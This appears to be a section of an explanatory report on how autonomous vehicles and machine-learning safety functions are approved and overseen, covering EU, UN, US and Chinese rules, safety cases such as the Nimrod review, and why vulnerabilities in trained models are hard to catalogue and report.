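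Article 15 of the AI Act is unusual in naming attacks on trained models. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples where appropriate. The Act sets no pass mark, so the article alone doesn't settle whether a system is acceptable if, for example, an attack with stickers works in 6 percent of tests. The standards meant to give such details will matter more than the article's wording.

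### Who checks

Under the UN system, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a vehicle type. For Regulation 155, an approval authority or a technical service first audits the company's security management and then examines the vehicle type. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the procedure, the authority must share its findings with other countries' authorities at least 14 days before a first approval, and they can comment. This makes it harder for a company to seek out the most lenient country, although the comments alone cannot block an approval.

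In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and a company that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. Self-certification lets a company release an improvement without waiting for approval, but the public may be exposed to a flaw before anyone outside the company has looked for it. Waymo's recalls came after its cars had passed school buses and entered closed lanes. Approval before sale might have missed those faults too, since a software release introduced one of them and rare situations are easy to leave out of a test.

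China's standard GB 44721-2026 requires an assessment of the company's capabilities, a review of its safety case, and confirmatory tests, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). The drafters included 18 vehicle manufacturers and a Baidu subsidiary. Their expertise is useful, but companies that help write a standard benefit from one that their existing products can meet.

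Under the EU regulation, manufacturers can check most machinery themselves. They need an outside body to assess a safety function that relies on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, such as a camera system that learns to detect people near a robot. The wording is unclear about whether this includes a model that is trained once and then left unchanged. If such models are excluded, a manufacturer could avoid outside review by never letting its model learn after sale, even though an unchanging model can also fail to recognise a crouching worker.

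### Claim, argument and evidence

No list of tests covers every street, so a car can pass them all and still be unsafe. The UN rules therefore rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after sale than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to a session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The regulation on EUR-Lex already requires similar documents for EU approval of fully automated vehicles.

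A safety case has three parts. The claim says what is true of the system, the evidence consists of facts such as test results, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An invented example for a driverless car that loses its connection might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A car that loses its connection on an expressway leaves the traffic lane before it stops |
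| Argument | The car notices the loss within two seconds, and everything it needs to reach the shoulder is on board |
| Evidence | Logs from 10,000 deliberately cut connections, a review of everything the car receives from the network, and 300 track tests in which the car always reached the shoulder |

The table makes the weak points easier to find. By the rule used for crash-free miles, 300 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1 percent. At that rate, if 100 cars lost their connection at once, one might stop in a live lane. The tests involved one car at a time, so they don't show what happens when other stranded cars have filled the shoulder. A reviewer could ask for a test with many cars or for a narrower claim.

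Critics say that a safety case can become paperwork, written to get approval for a system that everyone involved already believes is safe. The best-known example involves a conventional aircraft, a British military Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case should have revealed the design flaws behind the fire. It had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and the work suffered from a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

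Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, also argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She therefore recommends trying to show how it could be unsafe. An author can do both, but only the argument for safety helps meet the approval deadline.

Defenders reply that an independent reviewer can look for the missing hazards. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had failed to read the reports it was supposed to check. A reviewer therefore needs time, the right expertise, access to the original data and the power to refuse approval, as well as independence.

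Monitoring after sale can correct some of the mistakes that reviewers miss. If the safety case claims that cars stop for stopped school buses, a car that passes one is evidence against that claim, and the company should have to revise the case. The UN rules require continuous monitoring, which suits changing software better than a single approval. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* quotes an official of the motoring federation who calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, and UN experts are already planning amendments.

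### Why AI weaknesses are hard to report

Most reporting of software vulnerabilities relies on a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). An entry typically identifies a product, the affected versions and the flaw, so users can look for a patch. This works for the conventional parts of an AI product, such as a monitor that accepts unsigned files.

The vulnerability catalogue works less well for trained models. An altered stop sign may mislead many companies' models to different degrees, so it is unclear which products the entry should list. Retraining may reduce the attack's success rate from 80 to 20 percent, but the catalogue has no obvious way to record a flaw that is mostly fixed. An attacker can find some input that misleads almost any model, and there is no agreed success rate below which such a weakness stops being a vulnerability.

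Outsiders often can't verify a report either. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, in *Position*, point out that companies keep their models and data confidential, whereas researchers can usually inspect the flawed part of a conventional program. They add that it can be unclear who is responsible for fixing an AI vulnerability. If a carmaker builds on a supplier's model that was trained on someone else's data, each company can plausibly say that another is responsible.

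Incident reports have a different problem, because they usually start from harm. Bieringer and colleagues examined a reporting format from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its 29 fields cover matters such as who was harmed, but none covers the attacker or the weakness they exploited. If a driver ignores a false speed limit and nobody is hurt, there may be no incident to report, although the same sign could cause a crash the next day. Only one of the nine databases they compared focused on AI security, and only three accepted direct submissions.

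They conclude that adapting existing systems is "doomed to fail" and propose an independent body to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents. That conclusion goes further than their evidence. A catalogue could add fields for the attack's success rate, the test conditions and the model version, and a trusted laboratory could verify a report without publishing the model. Reporting also needn't depend on harm, since airlines are supposed to report every case of satellite spoofing.

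Deciding how much to disclose is harder, because a report detailed enough to help other manufacturers can also help attackers. The usual compromise is to tell the manufacturer first and publish once a patch is available. A flaw in a trained model may never be completely patched, so someone has to decide when a partial patch justifies publishing the report.

Some new duties are triggered by a vulnerability. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products, including industrial controllers, to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting it. The Act excludes medical devices and type-approved vehicles, which have their own rules. The 24 hours also begin only when the maker learns of the attack, and it may never learn of an attack that used a sticker on a sign if someone has already peeled the sticker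 off.

Courts can sometimes obtain evidence that reporting systems miss. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that lets judges require manufacturers and operators to hand over complete driving records when the cause of a crash is disputed, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. These records can help show whether a car misread a genuine signal or correctly processed a false one, if the car kept the raw sensor data as well as its interpretation of that data.
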